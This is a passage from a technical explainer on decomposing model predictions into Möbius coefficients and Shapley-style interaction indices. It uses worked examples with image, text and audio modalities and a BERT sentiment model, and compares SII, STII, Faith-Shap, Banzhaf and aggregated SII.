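| T | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** |
| IT | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.15 | **0.15** |
| IA | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0** |
| TA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | **−0.05** |
| ITA | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.45 | **0.30** |

In the last row, for example, the image step subtracts the score of TA (1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75), the text step subtracts the current entry for IA (0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45), and the audio step subtracts the current entry for IT (0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30). The order of the players doesn't affect the result. Replacing every subtraction with an addition turns the coefficients back into scores.

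Each player belongs to half of the 2^n coalitions, so n players take n · 2^(n−1) subtractions, or 12 here. *Trimmed Moebius Inversion and Graphs of Bounded Degree* (2008) calls the general method Yates's algorithm and compares it with computing each coefficient separately, which requires 3^n table look-ups. For 20 players, that is about 3.5 billion look-ups, compared with 10.5 million subtractions. *Fast Möbius inversion in semimodular lattices and U-labelable posets* (2016) extends the method to a wider class of ordered structures, with one operation for each link between neighbouring elements. Neighbouring coalitions differ by one player, which again gives n · 2^(n−1) operations.

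Running the model usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The table for 20 players requires about a million model runs, which would take 29 hours at a tenth of a second each. A laptop can do the 10 million subtractions in well under a second.

The seven coefficients for the video clip add up to 1.00, the full score. Image, text and audio contribute 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 on their own. The interaction between image and text adds 0.15, and the interaction between text and audio subtracts 0.05 because the two overlap slightly. The largest interaction, 0.30, appears only when all three are present.

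### The same pair in a different context

The image–text coefficient of 0.15 is the interaction without audio. With audio present, the interaction is

1.00 − 0.40 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.45

The difference is the three-way coefficient. *GRALIS* (2026) derives that a pair's discrete derivative in a given context is the sum of the coefficients of all sets that contain the pair and otherwise only members of that context. Here those sets are IT and ITA, so the derivative is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. Both numbers also appear after the text step of the fast algorithm, where the entries for IT and ITA are 0.15 and 0.45.

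For the other two pairs, the conclusion depends on whether the third modality is present. The interaction between image and audio is zero without the text and 0.30 with it. Text and audio overlap without the image (−0.05) and reinforce each other with it (0.25). A Möbius coefficient of zero for a pair therefore doesn't mean that the pair never interacts, and anyone who reads the pair terms without the three-way term could easily misinterpret the model's prediction for the clip.

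The Möbius coefficient of a set is the set's discrete derivative when every other player is absent. Fumagalli and colleagues define a counterpart, the co-Möbius coefficient, as the set's discrete derivative when every other player is present. It equals the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all sets that contain the given set.

| Set | Möbius (others absent) | Co-Möbius (others present) |
|---|---|---|
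| I | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| T | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| IT | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| IA | 0 | 0.30 |
| TA | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| ITA | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Sum** | **1.00** | **3.00** |

A single player's co-Möbius coefficient is the drop in score when that player is deleted from the full input. This is the shortcut that counted the interaction twice in the pneumonia example, and with three players it counts the three-way coefficient three times. The 0.30 for ITA is part of all seven co-Möbius coefficients, which is the main reason they add up to 3.00. Adding the single players, subtracting the pairs and adding the triple gives 1.70 − 1.00 + 0.30 = 1.00.

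Despite this awkward sum, co-Möbius coefficients have a practical advantage for small sets. The co-Möbius image–text coefficient of 0.45 comes from inputs missing at most two of the three modalities, while the Möbius coefficient of 0.15 comes from inputs that always lack audio and in one case lack everything. If heavily masked inputs confuse the model, the 0.15 is less trustworthy. The next section builds Shapley-style indices, which average over contexts between these extremes.

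### Functional ANOVA

Statisticians reached the same decomposition by another route, functional ANOVA, which splits a function of several inputs into a constant, a function of each input alone, a function of each pair, and so on. The function for a pair is the model's output averaged over all the other inputs, minus the constant and the functions of the two inputs alone. This is Möbius inversion applied to functions instead of numbers. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that each Möbius coefficient of a local game equals the corresponding functional ANOVA effect, evaluated at the input being explained.

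For example, suppose F = x₁ + x₁x₂, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and absent inputs are filled in by averaging over their values. At the input (1, 1), the scores with neither input, x₁ alone, x₂ alone and both are 0, 1, 0 and 2, so the main effects are 1 and 0 and the interaction is 1. At (−1, 1), the scores are 0, −1, 0 and −2, so the main effects are −1 and 0 and the interaction is −1. The signs differ, but at both inputs the first main effect is the value of x₁ and the interaction is the value of x₁x₂. Similarly, a model whose image–text interaction is +0.15 for one clip and −0.15 for another may be combining image and text in the same way for both.

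When the inputs are independent, as here, the effects are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the prediction. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) states this result and credits it to Hoeffding (1948) and Stone (1994). In the example, x₁ and x₁x₂ each have variance 1, and F has variance 2. A radiograph and its report are far from independent, so these properties may not hold for multimodal data.

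The averaging rule determines which functional ANOVA results, so the three kinds of reference from the previous section give three versions. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, with a fixed baseline, the effect of a set S is the sum of the terms in the model's Taylor expansion around the baseline that involve every member of S and no other inputs. For the product model F = x₁x₂, the only such term for the pair is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). At the input (1, 1), this equals (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂), the interaction found earlier.

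The link also applies to models that output more than one number. A survival model, for example, predicts how a patient's chance of survival changes over time. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) defines a separate game at each point in time, so every coefficient becomes a curve over time. An interaction could be strong in the first year and absent by the fifth.

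### An exact version for dependent categorical inputs

When inputs are correlated, Möbius inversion of conditional averages no longer gives a clean ANOVA, as in the additive example, where it produced an interaction of −2ρ. The decomposition for categorical inputs by Ferrere and colleagues avoids this problem by using different building blocks. For two yes-or-no inputs, the pair's building block is +1/p when the inputs match and −1/p when they differ, where p is the probability of that combination of values. Averaging the product of this block and any function of the first input weights each combination by p, which cancels the 1/p. For each value of the first input, the function's value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the average is zero. The same holds for the second input, so the pair's block is uncorrelated with every function of either input alone, however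 strongly the inputs depend on each other.

Ferrere and colleagues then solve a system of linear equations for the weight of each building block. If the inputs are independent, the result is the same as Möbius inversion of the conditional averages. They checked this case on two datasets in which every combination of categories is equally likely. Computing the full decomposition and the resulting Shapley values took 0.5 seconds on the dataset with six variables and 1,728 combinations, and 54 seconds on the one with eight variables and 12,960 combinations. The Shapley values agreed closely with estimates from KernelSHAP.

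For larger problems, Ferrere and colleagues use the fact that most combinations of values never occur in the data. A dataset with r distinct inputs needs only r building blocks. They add these one by one, starting with single variables and skipping any block that earlier ones already determine. For example, a mushroom dataset has 22 variables and around 10¹⁴ possible combinations but only 8,124 records. On this dataset, 86 building blocks for main effects reproduced the classifier's output almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds.

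That model hardly needed interactions, but other models did. For a model that classifies poker hands, main effects explained 0.3% of the variation in the output, as expected, since no single card makes a pair or a flush. For a model that recognises handwritten digits from black-and-white pixels, main effects explained 54%, and 10,000 building blocks explained 86% after 15 minutes of computation. Ferrere and colleagues took a shortcut for the digits by searching only for interactions between neighbouring pixels. This makes sense within an image, but a pixel and a word can't be neighbours in a comparable way.

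Starting with the smallest sets favors simple explanations, but as with the dog-and-cat pictures, data with missing combinations can't confirm that the model works that way.

### When either input is enough

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the radiograph or the note indicates pneumonia, and in this case both do. The score is 0 with neither input and 1 with one or both, so the Möbius coefficients are 1 for the image, 1 for the text and −1 for the pair. The −1 is needed because the image and text coefficients add up to 2, while the score with both inputs is only 1. The two inputs do not conflict, though a negative interaction is easily misread that way.

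Even a simple rule can require many Möbius terms. If any one of n inputs is enough, every non-empty set has a coefficient of +1 when its size is odd and −1 when it is even. With ten inputs, that is 1,023 nonzero terms. This rule is a logical OR, which takes many terms to express because each term works like a logical AND, contributing only when all its members are present.

AND-OR decompositions add OR terms, which contribute when at least one of their members is present, so the either-input rule needs a single OR term of size 1. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that an OR term is an AND term with "present" and "absent" swapped, which makes it closely related to the co-Möbius coefficient. *Bi-capacities* (2007) gives the identity behind this relation. Apart from the sign, a game's co-Möbius coefficients are the Möbius coefficients of its conjugate, the game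 in which a coalition's value is how much the total falls when that coalition is removed. One can write the video clip's score entirely in OR terms by taking its co-Möbius coefficients and reversing the sign for pairs, which is why the alternating sum came to 1.00.

A game therefore has an all-AND description, an all-OR description and infinitely many mixtures. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues choose a mixture by splitting each coalition's score into an AND part and an OR part. Following a procedure from *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), they use an optimiser to adjust the split to minimise the sum of the terms' absolute sizes. For the either-input rule, the all-AND description has a total size of 3 and the single OR term has a size of 1, so the optimiser finds the OR.

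This flexibility makes it harder to separate main effects from interactions. For example, a purely additive game in which each of two inputs adds 1 can be described exactly by two main effects of 1. It can also be described by one AND term of 1 and one OR term of 1 for the pair, since only the OR term contributes when one input is present and both terms contribute when both are. Counting the terms for non-empty sets, both descriptions have a total size of 2, so minimising total size does not favour the one without interactions. The plain Möbius decomposition always gives an interaction of zero here, so it seems the safer choice for testing whether a model combines its modalities. AND-OR terms are better for describing redundancy briefly once someone has established that it exists.

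Lou and colleagues used AND-OR terms to compare language models. They gave two models the same prompt, chose a next word that both rated highly, and decomposed each model's log-odds for it. They used ten meaningful words from the prompt as players, which required 1,024 runs per model. In one of their examples, "strong" and "spatial" form an AND term of 0.87, which favours the next word "variation". In another, "fly" and "airspace" form an OR term of −0.53, which counts against "rules". They count an interaction as shared if it has the same words, type and sign in both models.

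A pair of models typically shared between 2 and 22 interactions per prediction and differed on 58 to 78. The shared interactions were stronger and involved fewer words. Lou and colleagues attribute 61% to 77% of the more advanced models' prediction scores to shared interactions, even across model families. They conclude that these models may be converging on common patterns of inference.

The percentages can overstate how much the models agree, because the measure adds up the unshared terms before taking the absolute value, so terms of opposite sign cancel. If two models shared one term of +1 and one of them also had unshared terms of +5 and −5, that model would score as 100% shared. Lou and colleagues argue that these cancelling terms are noise. That may be true of the full prompt, but on a masked prompt only one of them may be active, and the models could then disagree completely. The study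 also covers only 20 prompts from each of two datasets and open models of up to about 14 billion parameters.

### "Never fails to impress"

A six-word film review shows how much a word's effect can depend on its context. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) tests the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" on a BERT language model trained to judge whether reviews are positive. Each word is a player, so there are 64 coalitions.

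The model scored the full sentence at +0.98. In the Möbius decomposition, "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, as they would in most reviews. Their joint coefficient is strongly positive because together they form a double negative. "Impress" is positive by itself. When Kang and colleagues masked "never", leaving roughly "her acting fails to impress", the score fell to −0.96.

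Masking "never" lowers the score from 0.98 to −0.96 and removes the 32 coefficients whose sets contain the word, so these must add up to 0.98 − (−0.96) = 1.94. This sum is the word's co-Möbius main effect. Its Möbius main effect, which is its own coefficient, is negative, so its interactions contribute more than 1.94. The Möbius effect describes the word by itself, where it suggests a bad review, and the co-Möbius effect describes it in this sentence, where it makes the review good. A Shapley value would merge the two into one number per word, and Kang and colleagues point out that this hides the double negative.

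### How far exact computation goes

Exact decomposition takes 64 runs of the model for six words and only eight for three modalities, so it is easy when the players are whole modalities. It takes a lot of compute at around 20 players and becomes impossible soon after. Kim and Park's robot tasks, with 12 to 24 blocks, would need between 4,096 and 16.8 million simulated episodes each, and many more if each success rate were estimated from repeated episodes. Kang and colleagues consider a prompt of 8,000 words, which has 2^8000 coalitions, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The decomposition would have as many coefficients, too many for anyone to read.

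Random error in the scores is a problem well before that point. A coefficient for k players combines 2^k scores, so if the scores have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the coefficient's error has standard deviation σ · √(2^k). If σ is 0.02 in the video example, this is 0.04 for a pair and 0.057 for the triple, so the three-way interaction of 0.30 is clear, but the text–audio overlap of −0.05 could easily be noise. For ten players, it is 0.64. This error matters for success rates and for chatbot answers sampled several times, but much less for a classifier that returns the same probability on every run.

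The simplest way to reduce the number of players is to keep some of the input always present, as Lou and colleagues do with every word outside their chosen ten. Each coefficient then also includes all of its players' interactions with the fixed part. If the audio in the video example always stays on, the image–text interaction is 0.45, and the original 0.15 can no longer be recovered. Another way is to merge players. If image and text form one player, its main effect is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.65 and its interaction with the audio is 0 − 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.25.

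Keeping many players is feasible only if most coefficients are close to zero. Kang and colleagues found that for three models with about 20 players each, a few thousand coefficients out of as many as a million were enough to reproduce the scores almost perfectly. Sparse algorithms are designed to find these coefficients without filling in the whole table.

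## How Shapley-style indices are built from Möbius coefficients

Because a full Möbius decomposition soon has too many terms to read, most explanations stop at a chosen order, usually one (a number for each player) or two (players and pairs). The larger sets still affect the score, so an index has to do something with their coefficients. Every index in this section adds them to the smaller sets with some weight:

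index(S) = Σ w · m(R)

where the sum runs over every set R that contains S, including S itself. The weight w depends on the sizes of S and R and, for some indices, on the chosen order. The coefficient of S always has weight 1. Fumagalli and colleagues use sums of this kind to compare a wide range of interaction measures.

Aggregated SII, STII and Faith-Shap assign each Möbius coefficient up to the reported order entirely to its own set of features, so they differ only in how they distribute the higher-order coefficients. The plain Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices do not depend on the reported order, so they add part of a pair's coefficient to each of its members even when the explanation also lists the pair.

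### Averaging over contexts

Most of these indices are averages of discrete derivatives over contexts. In the video example, the image–text pair has a discrete derivative of 0.15 without the audio and 0.45 with it. If an index gives the context with audio a weight of q, the pair's term is

(1 − q) · 0.15 + q · 0.45 = 0.15 + 0.30q

The 0.15 is the pair's own coefficient and the 0.30 is the three-way coefficient, so the weight on the three-way coefficient is simply q.

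The same reasoning works for any set S and any number of players. If the context C is random, m(R) is part of the discrete derivative of S only when C contains all the members of R outside S, so the weight of m(R) is the probability that this happens. In the formulas below, there are n players, and S, R and C have s, r and c members.

For the Shapley value, the context of player i is everyone who arrives before i in a random order. The coefficient m(R) counts when i arrives last among the r members of R, which has probability 1/r:

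φᵢ = Σ m(R) / r

This is the equal split of Harsanyi's dividends. The image in the video gets 0.30 + 0.15/2 + 0/2 + 0.30/3 = 0.475. The text gets 0.35 and the audio 0.175, and the three values add up to 1.

The Shapley interaction index (SII) applies the idea to larger sets by merging the members of S into one artificial player, so that they all arrive together:

SII(S) = Σ [ c! (n − c − s)! / (n − s + 1)! ] · Δ_S(C)

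Here and below, the sum runs over every context C that contains no member of S. The r − s other members of R all come before the merged player with probability 1/(r − s + 1), so a pair's index includes half of each three-way coefficient that involves the pair and a third of each four-way one. For image and text, adding the pair's own coefficient to half of the three-way coefficient gives 0.15 + 0.30/2 = 0.30.

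In *Technical Note*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe SII for a pair another way, as the change in one player's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. In the video, the image's Shapley value is 0.30 if the text is always absent and 0.60 if it is always present, so the difference is again 0.30. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also show that the index gives every context size the same total weight, however many contexts have that size.

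The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight instead:

Banzhaf(S) = Σ (1/2)^(n − s) · Δ_S(C)

This amounts to tossing a fair coin for each player outside S. All r − s other members of R are present with probability (1/2)^(r − s), which is the weight of m(R). The weighted version uses a coin that comes up "present" with probability p:

Weighted Banzhaf(S) = Σ p^c (1 − p)^(n − s − c) · Δ_S(C)

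The weight of m(R) is then p^(r − s). A p above one half gives more weight to fuller contexts, which is why FIxLIP uses this version. With p = 0.8, the image–text interaction in the video is 0.15 + 0.8 · 0.30 = 0.39.

The Shapley-Taylor index (STII) depends on the chosen order k. For sets smaller than k, the context is always empty, so the term is the Möbius coefficient itself. For sets of exactly k players, Dhamdhere and colleagues return to a random order of arrival, but without merging anyone. The context is everyone who arrives before all the members of S:

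STII(S) = (k/n) · Σ Δ_S(C) / (n − 1 choose c), for s = k

Under STII, m(R) counts towards the index of S only when the k members of S are the last k of the r members of R to arrive, which has probability 1/(r choose k). A pair therefore receives a third of the coefficient of any three-way set containing it, compared with half under SII. The context includes only the players that arrive before the first member of the pair, so STII gives more weight to smaller contexts.

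### Faith-Shap as a regression

Tsai and colleagues define Faith-Shap by how well its terms reproduce the table of coalition scores. The estimated score of a coalition is the sum of all terms, up to size k, whose members are all present. The estimate must be exactly right for the empty and the full coalition. For the other coalitions, Faith-Shap minimises the squared errors, each weighted in proportion to

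(n − 1) / [ (n choose c) · c · (n − c) ]

where c is now the size of the coalition. With four or more players, the smallest and largest of these coalitions have the most weight.

At order one, the solution is the Shapley value. At any order k, Tsai and colleagues prove that the terms for sets of exactly k players are also averages over contexts:

Faith-Shap(S) = [ (2k − 1)! / ((k − 1)!)² ] · Σ [ (k + c − 1)! (n − c − 1)! / (n + k − 1)! ] · Δ_S(C)

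If the same regression weights every coalition equally and doesn't have to match any score exactly, it gives an index called Faith-Banzhaf. Its top-order terms equal those of the Banzhaf interaction index.

### What a pair receives

One description fits all the top-order averages. Draw a number x between 0 and 1, then let each player outside S join the context independently with probability x. The weight of m(R) is the average of x^(r − s). As Tsai and colleagues lay out, mostly from earlier work in game theory, the indices correspond to different ways of drawing x. This table gives the share that a pair receives of one coefficient that contains it, for indices of order two:

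| Index | How x is drawn | Three members | Four members | r members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | all values equally likely | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/(r − 1) |
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | (1/2)^(r − 2) |
| Weighted Banzhaf | always p | p | p² | p^(r − 2) |
| STII | low values more likely | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/(r(r − 1)) |
| Faith-Shap | middle values more likely | 1/2 | 3/10 | 6/(r(r + 1)) |

Möbius and co-Möbius coefficients fit the same scheme, with x fixed at 0 and 1 respectively. SII, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap have the same weight in the three-member column because x averages one half for all three. Their weights differ in the four-member column, where the weight is the average of x². Since the mean of x is the same, this average is larger when x varies more. It is 1/3 for SII, 3/10 for Faith-Shap and 1/4 for Banzhaf.

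With four players, one can see the same numbers directly in the contexts. A pair has one empty context, two contexts with one other player and one context with both. The indices divide their weight among these sizes as follows:

| Index | Neither other player | One of them | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| STII | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 |

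The last column matches the four-member column of the previous table because the four-way coefficient affects the pair's discrete derivative only when both other players are present. A three-way coefficient counts in two contexts, the one with just its third member and the one with both other players. For STII, these contexts have weights of 1/6 (half of 1/3) and 1/6, which sum to 1/3, the same share as in a three-player game. Adding a fourth modality that has no effect therefore leaves the other terms unchanged.

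### What a single player receives

If each pair receives half of a three-way coefficient, the three pairs together receive 1.5 times that coefficient. The single players must then receive a total of −0.5 times the coefficient for the terms to add up to the score.

Let b be the share of an r-member coefficient that each pair receives and a the share that each single player receives. The coefficient has r members and r(r − 1)/2 pairs. Its members are interchangeable and nobody else gets anything, so efficiency requires

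r · a + [ r(r − 1)/2 ] · b = 1

This gives a = 1/r − (r − 1)b/2. For each coefficient size r, the only free choice in an efficient index of order two is therefore the share b for each pair, which determines the share a for each single player.

STII divides the whole coefficient among the pairs and leaves nothing for single players. Aggregated SII keeps SII's pair terms and lowers the Shapley values to compensate. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define it for any order k:

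Aggregated SII(S) = Σ B_j · SII(S ∪ K)

where the sum runs over every set K of j players outside S, for j from 0 to k − s. The B_j are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that starts 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. At order two, a main effect is the player's Shapley value minus half of the SII of each pair it belongs to.

These numbers keep the sum of all terms equal to the sum of the Shapley values as the order rises. Reporting a pair adds its SII and subtracts half of that SII from each of its two members, so the net change is zero. Reporting a triple adds its SII, subtracts half of that SII from each of its three pairs, and adds a sixth of it to each of its three members, so the net change is 1 − 3/2 + 1/2 = 0.

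In terms of Möbius coefficients, aggregated SII gives m(R) the weight

Σ (r − s choose j) · B_j / (r − s − j + 1)

in the term for S, again with j from 0 to k − s. For a single player at order two, this simplifies to 1/r − 1/2. (The printed version of Bordt and von Luxburg's Theorem 6 has a different binomial coefficient, which would give +1/12 instead of −1/6 for a three-way coefficient. Their definition gives −1/6.)

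For order two, each single player receives these shares of one coefficient that contains it:

| Index | Three members | Four members | r members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated SII | −1/6 | −1/4 | 1/r − 1/2 |
| STII | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | −1/5 | −2(r − 2)/(r(r + 1)) |

A small regression confirms the Faith-Shap entry for three members. Take three players whose score is 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise. Each player has the same term a and each pair has the same term b. The estimate must be exact for the full coalition, so 3a + 3b = 1. The estimated score is a for one player and 2a + b = a + 1/3 for two players, while the true score is 0 in both cases. The six coalitions of one or two players have equal weight, so the best a minimises a² + (a + 1/3)². This gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

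For larger coefficients, Tsai and colleagues' theorem gives the weight of any m(R) above the reported order:

(−1)^(k − s) · [ s/(k + s) ] · (k choose s) · (r − 1 choose k) / (r + k − 1 choose k + s)

With k = 2 and r = 4, a pair's weight is 1/2 · 1 · 3/5 = 3/10 and a single player's is −1/3 · 2 · 3/10 = −1/5. The weights of the six pairs and four players sum to 6 · 3/10 − 4 · 1/5 = 1, as required. The weights also sum to 1 for aggregated SII (6 · 1/3 − 4 · 1/4) and STII (6 · 1/6).

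These negative shares can make a main effect misleading. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model that adds three on-off inputs and c times their product, so each input contributes 1 by itself. STII gives each input a main effect of 1 and each pair an interaction of c/3. SII gives each pair c/2. Subtracting half the value of each pair that includes an input from that input's Shapley value of 1 + c/3 leaves a main effect of 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3.) If c is more than 6, all three of these main effects are negative, although adding any input to any coalition raises the score.

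The effect is larger for larger sets. For a set of 20 players, aggregated SII gives the pairs a total of 10 times the set's coefficient and the single players −9 times. Faith-Shap gives them about 2.7 and −1.7 times. Sets this large can't occur with two or three modalities, but they can when the players are dozens of patches and words. A single interaction among many of those players could then make all the main effects look smaller than they are.

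### The three-modality example at order two

The indices give the following terms for the video clip. Aggregated SII and Faith-Shap share a column because they give three-member coefficients the same weights, and the clip has no coefficients with more than three members.

| Term | Möbius | SII | Banzhaf | Aggregated SII and Faith-Shap | STII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
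| Text | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Audio | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Image–text | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Image–audio | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Text–audio | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.30 | – | – | – | – |
| **Sum** | **1.00** | **1.55** | **1.475** | **1.00** | **1.00** |

Aggregated SII gives the image a main effect of 0.475 − ½ · (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.25, which can also be computed directly from the Möbius coefficients as 0.30 − 0.30/6. The main effects add up to 0.45 and the pairs to 0.55 under aggregated SII, compared with 0.60 and 0.40 under STII. The share of the score assigned to interactions therefore depends on the index, even though the model, the reference and the coalition scores are the same.

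The SII column sums to 1.55 because its single-player terms are Shapley values, which already sum to 1, and the pair terms are added to them. The Banzhaf column has the same problem, and its single-player terms sum to only 0.925 because each player receives a quarter of the three-way coefficient, which leaves the last quarter, 0.075, unassigned.

The Möbius coefficient for text and audio is −0.05 because they overlap slightly when the image is absent. Every order-two index in the table is still positive for this pair, because each adds at least a third of the three-way coefficient of 0.30. With weighted Banzhaf, the sign depends on p, since −0.05 + 0.30p is negative for p below 1/6 and positive above it. A positive order-two term is reasonable as an average, but the explanation no longer shows that text and audio overlap when the image is absent.

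Faith-Shap's regression estimates the score for image and text as 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.70, but the model's score is 0.65. Every estimate for two modalities is 0.05 too high and every estimate for one modality is 0.05 too low, while the estimates for the empty and full coalitions are exact. Faith-Banzhaf has the same pair terms but main effects of 0.225, 0.125 and 0.025 and a constant of 0.0375. Its estimates are off by 0.0375 for all eight coalitions, including the empty and full ones.

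In every efficient column, a player's main effect plus half of each of its pair interactions equals its Shapley value. For the image, this gives 0.25 + ½ · (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.475 under aggregated SII and 0.30 + ½ · (0.25 + 0.10) = 0.475 under STII. The rule follows from the efficiency equation above, which rearranges to a + (r − 1)b/2 = 1/r. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) describes this as a hierarchical decomposition, in which the explanation of a pair is part of the explanation of its members.

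They also build STII's pairs from Shapley values alone, by treating one player's Shapley value as the score of a new game among the other players. When only the image is present, its Shapley value is 0.30. It becomes 0.375 with the text, stays at 0.30 with the audio, and is 0.475 with both. In this new game, the Shapley value of the text is

½ · (0.375 − 0.30) + ½ · (0.475 − 0.30) = 0.125

and that of the audio is 0.05, so the image's 0.475 splits into 0.30 + 0.125 + 0.05. Running the procedure the other way round, the image's effect on the text's Shapley value is also 0.125. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two directions always add up to the pair's STII, which here is 0.25.

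A word's effect by itself can have the opposite sign from its effect in a sentence, as with "never" in the film review. Fumagalli and colleagues applied a sentiment model to "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". In this example, "but" has a negative Möbius main effect and a positive Shapley value. Aggregated SII at order two explains the difference by showing strong positive interactions between "bad" and "but" and between "but" and "enjoyable".

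### From order one to order n

Aggregated SII, STII and Faith-Shap all range from the Shapley value at order one to the full Möbius decomposition at order n. The Shapley value spreads every interaction over single players, and each higher order adds more detail about the interactions.

In the video example, the highest order is three. At this order, aggregated SII subtracts half of the triple's SII of 0.30 from each pair, so image–text becomes 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. It also adds a sixth of the triple's SII to each main effect, so the image goes from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. All the terms now equal their Möbius coefficients. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this holds at the highest order for any number of players.

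They also prove that a much lower order is often enough. Suppose the model is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k inputs, which statisticians call a generalised additive model of order k. Then aggregated SII, STII and Faith-Shap of order k all equal the Möbius coefficients, because the indices differ only in how they weight coefficients above order k, and here those are all zero. If the three-way coefficient in the video were 0, all three indices would be 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for the modalities and 0.15, 0 and −0.05 for the pairs.

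The theorem holds for marginal replacement even when the inputs are correlated. For conditional replacement, it requires independent inputs, because correlated ones can produce coefficients for terms that aren't in the model. Bordt and von Luxburg use the additive model F = x₁ + x₂, from the section on references, as a counterexample. With a correlation of ρ, the conditional Shapley value of the first input is (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂. At ρ = 0.5 and x₁ = 1, this value is 1 when x₂ = 1 and 1.5 when x₂ = −1, although the second input doesn't change the first input's effect in the model. Marginal replacement gives 1 in both cases.

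If two efficient indices of the same order disagree, the model must have interactions above that order. In the video, the image's main effect is 0.25 under aggregated SII and 0.30 under STII, which shows that all three modalities interact. Agreement is weaker evidence that such interactions are absent, because large coefficients of opposite sign can cancel. Aggregated SII and Faith-Shap agree for any three-player game, so comparing them can't detect an interaction among three modalities.

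Bordt and von Luxburg propose a summary of how much interaction a model uses. They average the sizes of the sets in the full decomposition, weighting each by the absolute value of its coefficient. For the video clip, this is

(1 · 0.60 + 2 · 0.20 + 3 · 0.30) / (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30) = 1.73

A purely additive model has an average degree of interaction of 1. This measure is computed over whole datasets rather than single inputs. In a comparison of four types of model on four tabular datasets, more interaction did not reliably mean better accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, had a very high average degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than a model with no interactions. Its predictions are also easy to explain by showing those examples, so a model with a high degree of interaction can still be understandable.

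The full decomposition is also the hardest to estimate when each score is an average over replacement samples. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on a function whose output alternates between 0 and 1 in a multidimensional checkerboard pattern. At the inputs they explain, the function's only effect is an interaction among all the dimensions. With too few samples, the estimates contained false lower-order effects. For three dimensions, these disappeared with enough samples, up to a million for each score. For seven, the interaction was reliably detectable, but estimating it precisely would have taken too many samples. An unexpected pair interaction in a full decomposition may therefore be a sampling error, and repeating the calculation with more replacement samples is a sensible check.

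### When there are only two players

When an image and a text are the only players, most of these choices make no difference. The pair has a single context, the empty one, so any average over contexts gives the same interaction. There are also no coefficients above order two to distribute. Aggregated SII, STII and Faith-Shap of order two therefore all equal the Möbius decomposition. In the pneumonia example, each gives main effects of 0.20 and 0.30 and an interaction of 0.30.

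Published numbers for two modalities can still look different, mostly because of where the interaction ends up:

| What the explanation lists | Image | Text | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three efficient indices at order two | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.45 | – | 0.80 |
| SII or Banzhaf without adjustment | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.10 |

The Shapley values already include the interaction, half in each modality. The unadjusted indices in the last row count it twice because they also list it separately. Subtracting 0.15, half the interaction, from each modality's value turns the last row into the first. One paper may therefore report an image effect of 0.20 and another 0.35 for the same model behaviour.

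Papers may also split the interaction itself into halves. Baniecki and colleagues list 0.15 for the text's effect on the image's Shapley value and 0.15 for the reverse, so someone who reads only one direction would report half of the true interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg's bar charts likewise show half of a pair's interaction on each member's bar. Comparing interactions from two papers therefore requires checking whether each number is for the whole pair or for one direction.

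The serial Shapley value, an older approach that Baniecki and colleagues criticise, applies the Shapley value to a player's Shapley value while letting that player be present or absent. With two players, this moves a quarter of the interaction into each main effect. The pneumonia example would have main effects of 0.275 and 0.375 and a total interaction of 0.15. These terms also sum to 0.80, so a correct total does not guarantee that an explanation has separated main effects from interactions. A simple test of this separation is to run the method on a game where neither input has any effect without the other. The order-two indices above give main effects of zero in that game, while the serial Shapley value gives each input a main effect equal to a quarter of the score.

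## Choosing which index to report

All the indices in the previous section summarise the same coalition scores, so no experiment on the model can prove one right. The researchers who proposed them argue for them using axioms and small games in which a rival index gives strange numbers.

### Four axioms are not enough above order one

The Shapley value's four axioms have counterparts for indices that also report interactions. Tsai and colleagues state them for terms up to a chosen order k:

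- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each of its terms is the same weighted sum of theirs.
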